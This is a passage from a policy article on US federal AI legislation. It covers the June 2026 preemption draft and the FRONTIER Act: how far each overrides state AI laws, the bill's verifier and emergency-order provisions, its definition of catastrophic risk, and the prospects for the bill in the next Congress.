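The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. A law requiring employers to tell applicants about screening software would clearly have survived, but many other laws are harder to classify.

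If a state forbids chatbots to have sexual conversations with children, a company could put a filter between the model and the child, which looks like deployment, or train the model to refuse, which is development. In the open letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (Demand Progress, 2026), a coalition argued that training is the only way to stop a model from doing something dangerous. That is an exaggeration, since companies do block some requests with filters, but a filter alone might miss too much to satisfy the law. Critics of AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots that endanger children, had already complained that it would force companies to change how they train their models.

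Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects that courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites the Supreme Court case *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Court ruled against California because the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same reasoning, the draft would override a chatbot law if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they trained the model. Whether the law survived might then depend on how well filters worked at the time of the lawsuit.

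The definition of development also included evaluation before release, which matters to reliability critics who want companies to test products before selling them. A state that required a developer to prove its medical model accurate before release would therefore be regulating development.

The coalition also worried about self-driving cars. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky allow these cars to operate only if they can obey traffic laws and stop safely when their systems fail. Arkansas also requires them to handle railroad crossings. A court might well have upheld these laws as rules for using a car on public roads, but the coalition expected the cost of litigation to stop some attorneys general from enforcing even laws that would have survived.

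### Opposition from both groups

More than 130 organizations sent that letter to congressional leaders on June 18, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signers included the AI Now Institute, the consumer group Public Citizen, several unions and many children's advocates. They acknowledged that the draft had worthwhile provisions, but objected that it would not require "a single company to actually make its product safe". They would accept a federal floor of minimum rules that states could exceed, but not a ceiling. In their view, Congress should not displace state law in any area until it offers far stronger protection there.

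Consumer and civil rights groups also objected to what the draft left out. The Consumer Federation of America, in its *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), called for bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, and surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set each customer's price. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called it "unacceptable" to leave civil rights behind and warned that faulty AI would shut people out of jobs, housing and health care.

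She was speaking at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety-focused group that opposed the draft. The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", ArcaMax reported. The group released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states. It wrote in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that it had gathered thousands of petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Encode. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, had backed licensing for powerful models and sponsored SB 53. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the June 18 letter.

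Industry groups opposed the draft as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Safety groups rejected the deal even though it included many of their own proposals. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", explains that California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws as a foundation for stronger ones. The draft would have blocked those stronger laws from 2027 to 2029, when models will probably be more dangerous. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a modest federal law might have stayed in place long after it was out of date.

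Bullock nevertheless wanted to fix the draft rather than abandon it. He thought its frontier rules were the best yet proposed in Congress, because federal officials could set minimum standards that states can't realistically enforce. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and Illinois will require audits but won't license the auditors. He also warned that without a law, the government would keep improvising, as it had when it froze Anthropic's models in June. But he judged the draft "net-negative" as written because its preemption clause was so broad.

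Bullock's remedy was one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk and replace them with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support this or stay neutral. Reliability critics would keep the state laws they favor but gain nothing from Congress.

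### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan largely took that advice. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill kept the frontier rules, dropped most of the other provisions and narrowed preemption. Larger developers would have more duties.

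| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and register with the government |
| Very large | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

A large developer would have to register before working on a frontier model, naming its main owners and paying a fee, but the registration section gives officials no power to refuse to register it.

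Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. A verifier would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to address any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and the developer would have to send that judgment to the government. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

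Verifiers would have a strong reason to be thorough, because the government could revoke their licenses if they approved a model that turned out not to be safe enough. Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification, likes the bill because it would let competing verifiers improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

But the bill is weaker on what happens after a bad report. It fines developers that refuse access, miss deadlines or mislead the government, though it doesn't clearly fine those that answer on time and then ignore the advice. Bullock had criticized the June draft for the same reason.

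The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days, and a final order, which needs a full written finding and expires after 90 days. With one of each, the Secretary could stop a model for up to 135 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding.

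The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would rule out another improvised freeze like the one in June, unless officials gave a different reason for it.

The power might also go unused. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice, and Bullock wrote in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

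Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, so a developer that defied a final order for all 90 days could owe $900 million. Willful violations would be crimes. For most other duties, the maximum would be $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could also sue over those duties, but would have to step aside if the federal government sued over the same violations.

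### What counts as a catastrophe

Trahan's office says the bill's preemption matches the functions the federal government would take over. States could not impose new obligations on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk from frontier models. They would keep general laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules for AI they buy themselves.

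How much this leaves to the states depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition closely follows SB 53's and covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and involves a weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model that evades control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a faulty update to hospital software that gave 60 diabetic patients the wrong dose of insulin in one night would not count as a catastrophe. It would have enough victims and would arguably be a single incident, but the software would not have helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a dosing error without intent is not normally murder or assault. Hiring software that unfairly rejected a million applicants would be even further from meeting the definition.

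Federal law would therefore do nothing about either failure, but the states could still regulate both. This gives reliability critics a reason to prefer a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress counted dosing errors as catastrophes, developers would have to report on them, but states might lose the power to demand anything stricter. The June draft's definition was nearly as narrow, but the draft would have frozen state laws on all model development, including laws about harms that the federal rules didn't cover.

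The table applies both versions to some existing state laws. The first four answers for the June draft follow Bullock's analysis. The rest are inferences from the draft's wording and Trahan's summary of the bill.

| State law | Would the June draft override it? | Would the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes, on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
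| California's rule on disclosing training data | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| Idaho's safety rules for chatbots | Unclear | Probably not |
| California's ban on insurers letting AI refuse care | Probably not | Probably not |

The ban's scope and length are still uncertain. Trahan's office writes that states could not impose "new" obligations, but it names the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Its summary gives no end date, so the ban could last much longer than the draft's three years. The summary's list of barred obligations also omits two that were in SB 1047, the duty to take reasonable care and the duty to be able to shut a model down. A state could argue that it may still require them, and developers would probably sue.

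The narrower clause also weakens the sponsors' argument that the country needs one standard to avoid a patchwork. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are already very similar. States differ far more on AI therapy, which Illinois bans and Utah allows under conditions, and the FRONTIER Act would leave those differences in place. Bullock makes the better argument for the bill, which is that federal officials can enforce demanding rules on frontier developers and states mostly can't.

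Safety groups welcomed the changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, quotes both.

But the civil rights groups' complaint about omissions still applies. The bill would not help someone denied an apartment because of faulty software, and state law might not either, depending on where she lives.

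### A new Congress

The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and neither had acted by September 9. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

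As of early December, it is still a bill. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. A Democratic majority may well ask for more than Trahan could get this year. The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

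Likely additions include Subramanyam's containment rule and protection for whistleblowers. The June draft protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section. King would let officials lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. The Consumer Federation of America published its own blueprint for a "consumer-first Congress" a week after the elections.

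Trump has wanted to limit state AI laws since at least 2025, so he will probably still insist on preemption before signing a bill. A larger package could therefore be risky for reliability critics. If Democrats add federal rules on hiring software or children's chatbots, Republicans may ask to override state laws on those subjects too. If a weak federal chatbot rule replaced a strong state one, children in that state would be worse off than under the current bill.

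Negotiators will also face more state law than they did in June. The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.
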